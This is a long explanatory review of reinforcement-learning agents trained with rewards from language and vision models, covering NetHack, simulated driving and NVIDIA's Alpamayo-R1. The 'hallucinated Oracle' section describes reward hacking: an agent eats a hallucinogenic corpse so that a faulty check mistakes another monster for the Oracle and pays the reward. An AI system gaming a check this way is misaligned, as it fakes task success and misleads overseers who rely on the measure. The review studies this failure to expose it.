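The Monster Slayer's reward also encouraged attacks on the pet. The instruction to favor combat had no exception for pets, and Llama applied it literally in its preferences.

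Performance fell only slightly when the researchers cut the data from 500,000 pairs to about 100,000, whether they discarded the better games or the most unusual ones. It collapsed when only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

### The hallucinated Oracle

In the oracle task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained with both this reward and Motif's succeeded in about 30% of games. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier progress on the task without human demonstrations.

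When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays alive, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. The agent begins to hallucinate, which in NetHack means that monsters appear on the screen as other creatures, such as a yeti.
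4. It looks for another monster and stays close without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
5. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually appears as the Oracle. The task's software checks only whether a nearby character looks like the Oracle, so it records a success and gives the reward.

The agent trained on the task's reward alone did not discover this trick, and Motif's reward alone generally led to careful play that a human player would recognise. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unacceptable behaviour when added together. According to them, Motif's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it used to exploit the task's reward.

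The term slightly understates the fault in the task's reward. The check for the Oracle was faulty from the start, and the agent trained on that reward alone failed to exploit the fault only because it made no progress. AI feedback perhaps just made the agent capable enough to exploit it. This is still a serious problem for anyone who adds AI feedback to an existing reward, because the reward may have seemed safe only while agents were weak. The success rate did not reveal the problem, and the researchers had to examine the agent's games to find it.

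Rewording the prompt removed the behaviour. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty and to say which message showed an improvement towards the goal. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The new wording did not address hallucination, so the researchers had not corrected the fault and could hardly have predicted the effect. When the task was to maximise the score, the two prompts gave similar results.

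Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the task so that success counted only if the agent stood beside the Oracle and was not hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still found the Oracle in some games, but less often than in the original task. Agents trained with Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than those trained with the other methods. The 30% therefore mostly measures how often the agent managed the trick, and the corrected task is better evidence that Motif helps agents explore.

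### ONI: collecting feedback during training

Motif needs a billion steps of recorded play before it can begin, and the agent that made the recordings learned from the game's score. In a game without a useful score, such recordings might not exist. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, which removes the need for these recordings by collecting the language model's judgements while the agent trains.

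In ONI, the agent plays 480 copies of NetHack at once. ONI sends new game messages to a language model on a separate machine, which labels the newest first while the agent continues to play. In a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the labels into a reward. All three divide the reward by the cube of the message count, as Motif does.

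| Reward | What Llama decides | Reward for a message without a label | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Whether one message is helpful | 0 | 30,000 |
| Classification | Whether one message is helpful | 1 or 0, as predicted by a small network | 26,000 |
| Ranking | Which of two messages is better, if either | A graded value predicted by a small network | – |

Without AI feedback, the same system runs at about 32,000 steps per second, so the feedback slows it by 6% with hashing and 19% with classification.

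Hashing stores each label in a table and looks it up when the message appears again, so a label for "You kill the newt!" does not carry over to "You kill the gecko!". A classifier can generalise across similar messages, but it gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare artifact, whereas ranking can reward them differently.

The extra detail helped little in practice. Classification matched Motif in maximising the score and in reaching the third and fourth levels, and it came fairly close in the oracle task. Hashing did only slightly worse than classification, and ranking did no better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because the tasks take place so early in the game that the same messages keep recurring. They used the original oracle task with its faulty check, so an agent could succeed without finding the Oracle.

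The difference between hashing and classification became much larger when labels were scarce. In a test reported in the 2025 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels. Performance with hashing fell sharply, while classification did about as well as before. Running Llama on four graphics processors instead of the usual one produced many more labels, but agents trained with either method played no better.

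Whether ranking worked depended on how the pairs of messages were chosen. The agents encountered about 70,000 different messages, and if each was equally likely to be drawn, only one pair in 35,000 included the blank message. That message appears constantly during play, so an error in its reward repeatedly affects the agent. An agent trained on these pairs failed to learn. Ranking worked when the researchers drew messages in proportion to how often they occurred in the game.

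The size of the language model mattered less than in the original Motif experiments. Zheng and colleagues ran Motif again with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on either the score task or the oracle task. Presumably the newer small model already knew enough about NetHack to judge these short messages.

### How much of the gain needs a language model

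In the 2025 version of the ONI study, Zheng and colleagues added a comparison with their own variant of ELLM, Du and colleagues' goal-matching method. The variant makes no calls to a language model, so it needs much less computation. It represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, adds up the lists for all the words in a message, and does the same for a goal sentence. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two sums, divided by the cube of the message count.

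This simple reward nearly matched ONI and Motif on the standard tasks. Its goal sentence was the same human-written hint about monsters, gold and stairs that the language models had received, so a message that mentions killing or stairs would probably score fairly high on its wording alone. Much of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from that hint and the rule against repetition. Without the count, the simple reward failed completely, as Motif's had.

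A more complicated instruction required a language model. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collects gold but does not kill monsters, and another that kills monsters but does not collect gold. The two goal sentences share many words, and a reward computed by adding up word lists does not capture which activity each sentence forbids. That reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically. With ONI's hashing reward, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

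### Language models as players and as sources of reward

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) compared using a language model to choose actions directly with using its preferences to build rewards. They tested both approaches on difficult web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and the control of a simulated robot arm.

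OpenAI's GPT-4o played directly, using examples of expert play, reasoning step by step and criticising its own plans before acting. The researchers produced rewards with smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, and trained separate policies on those rewards by RL. The policies trained on the models' preferences did much better than GPT-4o in three domains and about equally well on the web pages.

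The researchers suspected that GPT-4o could not foresee the effects of its actions, so they tested how often a language model could predict the next observation. The model was right 65% of the time on the web pages, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model used as a judge does not need this ability, because it only has to recognise the better of two situations that have already occurred.

These results are for language models from 2024, two years before GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack by playing it directly. The small policy is still faster and cheaper. In one comparison, a language model fine-tuned on expert play had a success rate of 87%, against 72% for a policy trained on AI preferences, but the fine-tuning took about 350 times as much computation and required a large set of expert examples.

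Klissarov and colleagues also compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model: preferences between two observations, a direct score from 0 to 5, reward code, and similarity between embeddings. Only preferences worked in every domain. Direct scores were almost as good on the web pages but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall.

How well reward code worked depended on what the researchers gave the model that wrote it. On the robot tasks, code from GPT-4o led to a success rate of 79% when the model received an expert demonstration and 0% when it did not. Preferences from PaliGemma, which needed no demonstration, led to 72%. The margins of error were 7 and 8 points, so the code written with a demonstration had no clear advantage over the preferences.

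Policies trained on AI preferences averaged 89.9 on a scale that combines the four domains' own measures of success, compared with 86.3 for policies trained on rewards designed by people. Klissarov and colleagues treat the two results as comparable and do not claim that AI rewards are better in general. They had fine-tuned PaliGemma for the robot tasks, using image descriptions written by GPT-4o, after PaliGemma's original preferences produced a success rate of only 15% in one task.

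A small experiment shows why preferences can speed up learning. An agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the task's own reward came only at the end. The reward model trained on AI preferences also gave high values for picking up the key and opening the door. With it, the agent learned the task in far fewer steps than it needed with the original reward.

A language model's preferences are useful only if they reflect the game's rules. When the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, Llama's preferences no longer matched good play. They matched it again after the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

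The study also tested whether a prompt could replace Motif's count of repeated messages, since counting is difficult where no two observations are exactly alike. Llama, prompted to avoid sequences with repetition, compared short sequences of play instead of single moments. In NetHack, this worked about as well as the count, but only if the reward model took earlier observations into account and Llama supplied its preferences during training, as in ONI. The reward model needed the earlier observations because a single moment does not show whether the agent is repeating itself. With preferences collected in advance, performance collapsed, which the researchers attribute to how often the policy changes during RL.

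### MaestroMotif: one reward for each skill

Motif's reward encourages good play in general, and the Gold Collector has only one goal. But a task such as finding a shop, selling something and returning to the surface requires different behaviour at different times. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by training several skills, each with its own reward.

The researchers described five skills in ordinary language:

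- The Discoverer explores a level, collects items and survives fights.
- The Descender looks for stairs down.
- The Ascender looks for stairs up.
- The Merchant finds shopkeepers and trades with them.
- The Worshipper finds altars, which reveal whether an item carries a curse.

Klissarov and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 compare pairs of moments separately for each skill, and trained a reward model on each set of answers. Messages alone did not contain enough information to separate the skills, so the researchers also gave Llama the dungeon level, the character's experience level, and what had changed over the previous 100 steps.

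A reward describes what a skill should achieve, but not when the agent should use it. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote Python code to control this timing from the researchers' instructions. One part of the code determines when each skill may start and when it must stop. Another part switches between skills during training, for example by alternating between the Ascender and the Descender and calling the Merchant when a shopkeeper appears.

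Training the skills together in this way saves effort, because a Merchant trained alone would first have to learn to explore the dungeon and reach a shop, which other skills already do. A single network learns all five skills and receives a number identifying the active skill as an extra input.

After training, a user describes a task, and the 405-billion-parameter model writes a new program that selects the skills in a suitable order. For the shop task, the program might run the Descender until a shopkeeper comes into view, then the Merchant and finally the Ascender. The model also writes and runs tests for the program and corrects any errors it finds. The skills do not change, so a new task requires no further RL.

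The researchers tested MaestroMotif on reaching particular places, interacting with particular characters and completing sequences of goals. It clearly outperformed the earlier methods, including agents trained specifically for each task. The game supplied both measures, success rates and the number of objects collected, so the language models that supplied the rewards did not grade the results. However, the researchers chose both the skills and the test tasks, and skills such as trading and visiting altars fit those tasks closely. A task that needed a skill outside this set, such as casting spells, would require a new description, another round of preferences and more training.

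## Rewards from language and vision models in driving simulators, 2024 to 2026

Driving simulators supply images and measurements rather than text messages like NetHack's. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers turned this data into rewards with two methods already used in games. In one, a language model writes the reward code. In the other, the reward is based on the similarity between an image and a sentence.

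### Why driving rewards are hard to write

The aims of good driving conflict with one another. A car that brakes hard for a child jolts its passengers, and a car that passes a broken-down van may have to cross a lane line. Whoever writes the reward has to decide in advance how to weigh progress, comfort, safety and obedience to the rules. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) add in *VLM-RL* that drivers rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words.

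The experiments in CARLA show how much the details of a reward matter. One reward from an earlier study penalised only collisions, and the agent learned to stand almost still. Two others were weighted sums of nearly the same terms, which encouraged the agent to keep moving smoothly and penalised collisions, speeding and leaving the lane. Agents trained on the first completed 8% of test routes, while those trained on the second, called ChatScene, completed 73%.

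Collisions are also a poor source of information about danger. A competent driver seldom has one, and an agent that learns only from a collision penalty must crash to find out what is unsafe. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, notes that a rule based on distance treats a pedestrian waiting on the sidewalk much like one stepping into the road.

### REvolve: GPT-4 writes the code and people choose

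Eureka, the reward-writing system from robotics, needs an exact measure of success to pick the best of its candidates. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object that anyone who could write such a measure for driving could probably write the reward as well. They kept the language model as the programmer and had people do the picking:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of reward functions in Python, and each one trains its own driver in a simulator called AirSim.
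2. People watch pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better driver or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
3. An Elo system turns the choices into a score for each reward function.
4. GPT-4 receives high-scoring functions with the ticked comments. It either changes one component of a function or combines the best components of two.
5. A new function stays in the collection if its driver scores at least as well as the average of its group.

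The collection consists of several groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Eureka keeps only its current best candidate, so it risks settling too early on a mediocre design.

In REvolve, people give feedback by choosing between drivers and writing comments, while the reward code is AI feedback. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) went further in *CoRe*, where they worked with robot arms and used a VLM's preferences to select the reward code.

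Hazra and colleagues report that their REvolve agents outperformed those of other methods, including Eureka. Huang and colleagues compared REvolve with hand-written rewards by training new agents in CARLA on its best published reward function. In the town used for training, these agents completed 83% of test routes, against 73% for ChatScene. In four unfamiliar towns, they averaged about 55%, against about 72% for ChatScene. The human judgments used to develop REvolve's function were of drivers in a different simulator, so the comparison tests how well the finished code transfers. A new round of human judgments in CARLA might have improved it.

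### VLM-RL: one image and two sentences

VLM-RL uses CLIP, the model that gives images and text comparable embeddings. Unlike "open the drawer", the goal "drive safely" does not describe a state that a picture can show, so Huang and colleagues compare an image of the scene with two concrete sentences. The desired one says the road is clear with no car accidents, and the undesired one says two cars have collided. The image is an overhead view of the traffic, according to the group's later paper.

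$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v, u^{-})$$

Here *v* is the embedding of the image, and $u^{+}$ and $u^{-}$ are the embeddings of the desired and undesired sentences. The useful values of *R* lie in a very narrow band, so the method cuts off anything outside −0.03 to 0 and stretches the rest to a number *q* between 0 and 1. This number sets a target speed, and the reward depends on how well the car keeps to it:

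$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|s - q\,s_{\max}|}{s_{\max}}\right) f_{\text{centre}}\; f_{\text{angle}}\; f_{\text{stability}}$$

The car's speed is *s* and the maximum is $s_{\max}$. The three factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how close the car is to the middle of the lane, how well it points along the road and how little it weaves. The agent receives a separate reward for success.

Suppose the maximum speed is 30 km/h and the image has a similarity of 0.20 to the clear road and 0.22 to the collision. Then *R* is −0.01, *q* is 0.67 and the target speed is 20 km/h. A car driving at 26 km/h gets 0.8 for speed, and if it is slightly off centre (0.9) but otherwise perfect, its reward is 0.72. If another car then pulls out and the similarity to the collision rises to 0.26, *R* falls to −0.03 and the target speed to zero. The reward for the same driving drops to 0.12, and braking would raise it again.

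CLIP has no say in the steering. Its whole contribution passes through the target speed, and hand-written formulas do the rest.

The agents trained for a million steps in one small town with 20 other cars and no pedestrians or cyclists. The reward did not account for traffic lights. The simulator determined whether a trip succeeded, so the success measure did not depend on CLIP's rewards.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Success, training town | Success, average of four other towns |
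|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, collision penalty only | 0.4 | 0% | – |
| Hand-written, first weighted sum | 21.4 | 8% | – |
| Hand-written, ChatScene | 17.7 | 73% | 72% |
| REvolve | 18.4 | 83% | 55% |
| CLIP, yes-or-no reward of Baumli and colleagues | 0.5 | 0% | – |
| CLIP, undesired sentence only (LORD) | 0.2 | 0% | – |
| LORD with a reward for speed | 18.9 | 67% | – |
| VLM-RL | 19.3 | 93% | 86% |

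VLM-RL did best, and it also beat ChatScene in three of the four new towns. In the fourth, which has long highway routes, the two tied at 70%. The success rate was higher with both sentences than with only the desired one (75%) or only the undesired one (77%).

The two headline figures in the paper's abstract, 10.5% fewer collisions and 104.6% more completed routes, come from the end of training and match comparisons with different methods, REvolve for collisions and LORD with its speed reward for completed routes. At that point, 68% of VLM-RL's training episodes still included a collision, although an episode could run for three kilometres.

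### A second model for unusual moments

VLM-RL uses CLIP to compare every scene with the same two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. A cyclist swerving into the lane resembles neither. A larger model could describe such a scene properly, but Huang and colleagues report that it takes roughly half a second to two seconds to answer. At one answer a second, labelling every step of a million-step training run would take more than 11 days. DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL both keep the quick CLIP score at every step and call a second model only at selected moments.

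**DriveMind** calls it when the scene looks new. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, store the embeddings of recent images and measure how far the current one lies from its nearest neighbour:

$$\Delta_t = \min_{v' \in B} \lVert v_t - v' \rVert$$

*B* is the store. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, a small VLM with 256 million parameters writes two new sentences, one describing the present hazard and the other the ideal outcome. CLIP uses these sentences until the scene changes again. The small VLM learns to write them during training by imitating GPT-4o-mini, a larger OpenAI model, so three models shape the feedback that the driver receives.

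Novelty is an imperfect proxy for danger. A harmless street with unusual markings may trigger the VLM, while a familiar junction where another car is slightly too close may not.

The reward is a sum:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \rho_1\,(\text{speed} \times \text{lane terms}) + \rho_2\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v,u^{I}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v,u^{P})\right] + \lambda\cos(\hat{v},u^{I})$$

The embeddings $u^{I}$ and $u^{P}$ belong to the ideal and present sentences. In the last term, a small world model predicts the next image's embedding, $\hat{v}$, and the agent receives more reward if its action seems to lead towards the ideal. The weights $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and λ balance the terms. Wasif and colleagues describe the product of speed and lane terms as a hard safety veto, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. The zero doesn't affect the two language terms, so a car that has left its lane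 can still receive reward from them.

DriveMind averaged 19.4 km/h with 98% route completion and almost no collisions in the training town, and its success rate was more than 4% higher than those of the other rewards. VLM-RL's own paper reports 19.3 km/h and 97% for the same town. Results from separate papers are only roughly comparable, but these suggest that DriveMind is not a large improvement over VLM-RL on roads this simple.

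**DriveVLM-RL** calls the larger model when it detects certain road users. A fast object detector checks the front camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including giraffes. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, looks at three recent frames and writes a short description of the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. It may adapt one of ten standard descriptions or write its own. CLIP turns the description into a number:

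$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = g\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(c, u^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(c, u^{\text{risk}})\right]$$

Here *c* is the embedding of the camera image, and *g* is 1 if the detector has fired and 0 otherwise. This second score is added to VLM-RL's overhead score, and the sum, rescaled from a range of −0.1 to 0.2, sets the target speed as before. With an overhead score of 0.05 and a maximum of 30 km/h, the target is 15 km/h. If a cyclist appears and the camera image has a similarity of 0.18 to the clear road and 0.28 to the risk, the second score is −0.05 and the target drops to 10 km/h.

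Other cars do not trigger Qwen3-VL. The overhead score alone has to deal with them.

### Labelling while the car keeps driving

The agent in DriveVLM-RL does not wait for its rewards. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent drives and stores each step with the reward left blank.
2. A separate worker takes stored steps, runs the detector, CLIP and, where needed, Qwen3-VL, and fills in the blanks at about one Qwen3-VL label a second.
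3. The learner updates the policy, preferring steps that already have a reward.

This works because soft actor-critic, the RL algorithm, can learn from old experience. ONI used a similar arrangement in NetHack, and VLM-RL also added its CLIP rewards later, in batches.

The detector saves the least labelling time on busy streets, where the descriptions matter most. In four sample drives, it called Qwen3-VL on between 11% and 66% of frames. At one label a second, labelling a million steps would then take between about one and eight days, rather than more than 11. *EE-RL* (2026) instead uses a VLM as an expert that supplies driving experience alongside the agent's own.

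Once training ends, the developers discard CLIP, the detector and Qwen3-VL. The finished policy is a small network that can run fast enough to control a car, and a slow or invented answer from a VLM cannot affect the car while it drives. Mistakes in the rewards still can, because the policy learned from them during training.

### DriveVLM-RL in heavier traffic

Huang and colleagues added 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars and retrained every method. They tested each method on ten routes with three separately trained agents.

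| Reward | Success | Collisions per trip | Average speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, first weighted sum | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Hand-written, ChatScene | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| REvolve | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate, at 57%, but the hand-written reward sum was close behind at 50%. If each agent drove each route once, that is 17 successes out of 30 against 15. In the 2024 study, the same kind of sum had a success rate of only 8% and VLM-RL had 93%, so the ranking of rewards depends heavily on the set-up. The comparison also used the weaker of the two ChatScene versions from 2024, which was trained with a different RL algorithm.

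The paper puts more emphasis on its agents' low collision speed. The average of 1.8 km/h is based on about six collisions, and the standard deviation is 3.0, so two of the three agents must have averaged close to zero and the third about 5 km/h. VLM-RL collided half as often, but at higher speed.

All the agents did badly on unfamiliar maps. Across four towns they had not trained in, ChatScene, which uses a hand-written reward, averaged 14.3% success, VLM-RL 6.8% and DriveVLM-RL 5.8%. DriveVLM-RL again had the lowest collision speeds, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two. But its agents failed on 30% of routes in the training town even with no traffic, compared with 10% for ChatScene.

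Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could replace the penalty for collisions. They removed the penalty and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. During training, DriveVLM-RL's agents hit these road users 476 times on average, compared with 556 for ChatScene and 608 for VLM-RL. They call this a decisive advantage, but DriveVLM-RL's standard deviation was 176, larger than either gap. Its agents still hit hundreds of simulated people, so the method is far from suitable for learning on real roads.

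The ablations remove one part of DriveVLM-RL at a time:

| Version | Success | Average speed (km/h) | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57% | 14.5 | 0.20 |
| Overhead image in place of the camera image | 43% | 13.2 | 0.31 |
| No speed and lane terms | 40% | 14.0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL on every frame | 30% | 10.3 | 0.50 |

Querying the larger model more often made the driving worse. On an empty road, the model sometimes reported nonexistent hazards, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear, and the extra queries made the rewards lag behind the policy. The detector therefore seems to filter out bad feedback as well as save computation. Each reduced version had only one training run, and the complete version's success rate varied by 15 percentage points between runs, so the two smaller drops could be due to chance.

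A larger VLM with 8 billion parameters raised success only from 57% to 60%, while one with 2 billion lowered it to 43%. These figures again come from single runs. Qwen3-VL's task is close to picking a sentence from a short list, which may explain why the larger model helped so little.

### Can a similarity score measure distance and speed?

A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so two cars ten metres behind a stopped truck get the same CLIP score from an overhead image even if one is stationary and the other is doing 50 km/h. VLM-RL distinguishes them by using the speedometer reading. It gives both cars the same target speed, and only the fast one loses reward for exceeding it. Qwen3-VL can infer some motion from three frames, but CLIP then compares Qwen3-VL's sentence with only one frame.

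It is less clear how well the score reflects distance. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the score falls steadily as the car closes on the vehicle in front, so it carries some information about the gap. In a side collision, the similarity to the clear-road sentence hardly changed, and only the similarity to the undesired sentence reflected the crash. When the car ran off the road, both similarities fell together and the combined score stayed flat, because neither sentence mentions leaving the road. Only the lane terms could account for that error. The paper also offers a proof that maximising the score produces the desired driving, but the proof assumes that the embeddings capture the scene accurately, which is uncertain.

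The agents' performance depends heavily on the hand-written reward terms. In both studies, four rewards based on CLIP similarity alone produced agents that barely moved and completed no test routes. Adding a plain reward for speed raised the share of routes LORD completed from 0% to 67%.

An experiment with smaller CLIP models also suggests that a nearly constant signal may be enough for much of the route-following. During a side collision, the smallest model's score stayed near −0.02, which corresponds to a constant target of about a third of the maximum speed. Agents trained with that model drove more slowly than those trained with the largest, but they completed about as many routes in training. Results for the sizes in between were erratic. One model produced fast drivers with the most collisions, and another produced cars that drove at only 2 km/h. If the cut-offs of −0.03 and 0 were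 the same for every model, a slight shift in a model's typical scores would change the target speed everywhere, which could explain the erratic results.

Neither paper's ablations include the clearest test, which would keep the speed and lane terms and replace CLIP's score with a fixed number. DriveVLM-RL's do include the reverse, an agent trained on the language scores alone, which still reached 40%, compared with 57% for the complete version. Huang and colleagues say the drop occurs because an agent can satisfy the language scores by standing nearly still, but the table lists this agent's average speed as 14.0 km/h, almost the same as the complete version's.

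### Real images, but no real driving

Wasif and colleagues converted 10,000 real dash-cam images into overhead maps and compared the resulting CLIP rewards with those from CARLA. The two distributions were similar, with the share of images below any given score differing by at most 10.5 percentage points. But they could also be similar if CLIP gave high scores to the wrong images, so comparing its scores with human ratings of the same images would be more informative.

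To test DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues computed its reward from one recording of a full-size vehicle steering around an obstacle, so the reward had no influence on the vehicle. The reward turned negative as the obstacle came near and recovered afterwards. It is unclear why the obstacle set off the detector, which the paper describes as responding only to people, two-wheelers and animals.

The policy would also be hard to use in a real car because, like Roach, it steers by an overhead map that CARLA draws from the simulator's exact data. The car would have to build that map from its own sensors, or the policy could serve as a privileged teacher for a student model that drives from camera images.

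## AI graders and teachers at NVIDIA and Waymo, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA and Waymo use AI feedback for models that drive real cars, while the policies trained on CLIP and Qwen3-VL rewards were used only in simulation. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, has published experiments on individual parts of its training but few results from the road. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has a long record on the road but has published little about the AI system that grades its driving.

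### Explanations written by GPT-5

*Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents NVIDIA's vision-language-action model (VLA), which writes a short explanation before it plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. For example, it might write that the car is moving right to stay clear of construction barriers. The researchers hope that reasoning first will help in rare situations, where the model has few recordings to copy. Writing an explanation of about 40 word fragments takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan.

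To learn this, the model needed example explanations. The researchers found that some explanations in existing datasets gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others mentioned details irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather, or cited events that happened after the driver had acted. The first version of the paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes a dataset of 700,000 clips that the team built to avoid these faults. Each explanation has to name a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and may cite only causes visible beforehand.

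People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data. For the rest, the researchers used large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5:

1. Software finds a moment when the car's motion changes, for example from steady speed to braking.
2. GPT-5 looks at the two seconds before that moment and lists what could have influenced the driver.
3. It then receives the following six seconds and the car's recorded path, and identifies what the driver decided.
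4. It ranks the possible causes, keeps those that directly explain the decision and writes the explanation.

GPT-5 can see what happens next, so it has an advantage over its student similar to that of a privileged teacher in a simulator. The two-second limit in step 2 guards against the problem of the pedestrian behind the van by barring GPT-5 from citing a pedestrian who steps out later.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels. For 2,000 clips, it answered true-or-false questions about whether a label named the right decision, whether the causes it gave were present and whether they explained the decision. It agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. This figure measures agreement, not the share of labels that were correct. High agreement is also easier to reach when most labels are good. If people answered "true" to 85% of the questions, an evaluator that always answered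 "true" would agree with them 85% of the time.

GPT-5 scored the structured explanations 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. The human comparison is useful because without it, the only evidence for the quality of labels written by GPT-5 would be GPT-5's own scores.

### Three rewards

The driving model first learned to imitate the explanations and the recorded paths. It still sometimes cited causes that were not in the scene, or described one manoeuvre and planned another. The researchers therefore continued training it with RL, using three rewards.

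The first comes from an AI judge, a large reasoning model. It receives the camera images and the dataset's reference explanation, and grades the driving model's explanation from 0 to 5. A 5 means the behaviour and its causes fully match the reference. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 1 means the behaviour is wrong. Explanations that are unrelated or opposite to the reference get 0.

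Wang and colleagues argue that a model can recognise a good explanation even if it could not have written one, which is also the usual argument for AI judges in games. The reference makes the judge's task even easier. But the judge is told to score how well the explanation agrees with the reference, so if GPT-5's reference gives the wrong reason for a stop, a driving model that gives the right one loses points.

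The paper mentions DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason as examples of suitable judges but does not say which model supplied the grades. *Training Cars to Reason*, a news article on the system, also lists the reward model as undisclosed. The choice matters because the full-size Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, and a judge from the same family might misunderstand the same things.

The second reward measures whether the planned path matches the explanation. Software translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour the explanation describes. The reward is 1 if steering and speed both match, and 0 if they don't or if the software cannot interpret the explanation.

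The third reward concerns the path alone:

$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_{1}\,\lVert x - x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_{2}\,C(x) + \lambda_{3}\,J(x)$$

Here *x* is the planned path and $x_{\text{expert}}$ is the recorded one. $C(x)$ is 1 if the path leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, and $J(x)$ measures jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes. All three terms measure something undesirable, so the weights λ must be negative for the formula to work as a reward.

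Only the grade is AI feedback in the strict sense. The other two rewards apply fixed rules, and the third also compares the path with a recorded drive.

### Learning from a group of four attempts

The RL algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The driving model makes several attempts at the same clip, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the second network that many other algorithms, including the one that trained Roach, need to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation.

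In *Alpamayo-R1*, the comparison works as follows:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the reward $r_i$ for attempt *i* minus the group's average reward $\bar{r}$. The second formula turns the advantages into weights that add up to 1, and β controls how much of the weight goes to the best attempts. Training then raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its weight.

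Suppose a car is approaching construction barriers on its left. In the reference explanation, the car moves right to avoid them. The driving model makes four attempts. In the table, the judge's grade is the only reward, and β is 1.

| Explanation | Grade | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right to avoid the construction barriers | 5 | +2 | 70% |
| Moving right because the lane is narrower | 4 | +1 | 26% |
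| Slowing down for the car ahead | 2 | −1 | 3% |
| Keeping lane and speed on a clear road | 1 | −2 | 1% |

The average grade is 3. The first attempt gets more than two thirds of the weight, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar text for such scenes. The two poor attempts become less likely because probabilities must add up to 1. In the more common form of GRPO, a negative advantage lowers an attempt's probability directly.

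Only the differences between grades within the group affect the weights, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Grades of 4, 3, 1 and 0 would give the same weights, so it doesn't matter if the judge is equally harsh on every attempt. But if all four attempts get the same grade, each has a weight of 25% and the model learns nothing about which is best. GRPO also cannot favour a good explanation that appears in none of the attempts.

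The other rewards can change the ranking. Suppose the first attempt has an excellent explanation but its path goes straight ahead, while the second attempt's path does move right. If the researchers simply added the consistency reward to the grade, both attempts would total 5.

Another penalty keeps the driving model close to the version that learned by imitation, which limits the damage if the rewards are noisy or biased. OpenAI used a similar penalty when it trained its Minecraft agent.

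Grading every attempt with a large model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers selected clips on which the driving model's preferences disagreed with the rewards. The clip in the example would be a good choice if the model assigned the fourth explanation the highest probability. They mixed these clips with a similar number chosen at random to keep the training varied.

### What the AI judge added

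The researchers tested the rewards on a small version of the driving model with half a billion parameters. They added one reward at a time and measured the model's most likely plan for each recorded clip. The consistency column shows how well the paths matched the explanations, up to a maximum of 1.

| Training | Average distance from recorded path | Judge's grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
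|---|---|---|---|---|
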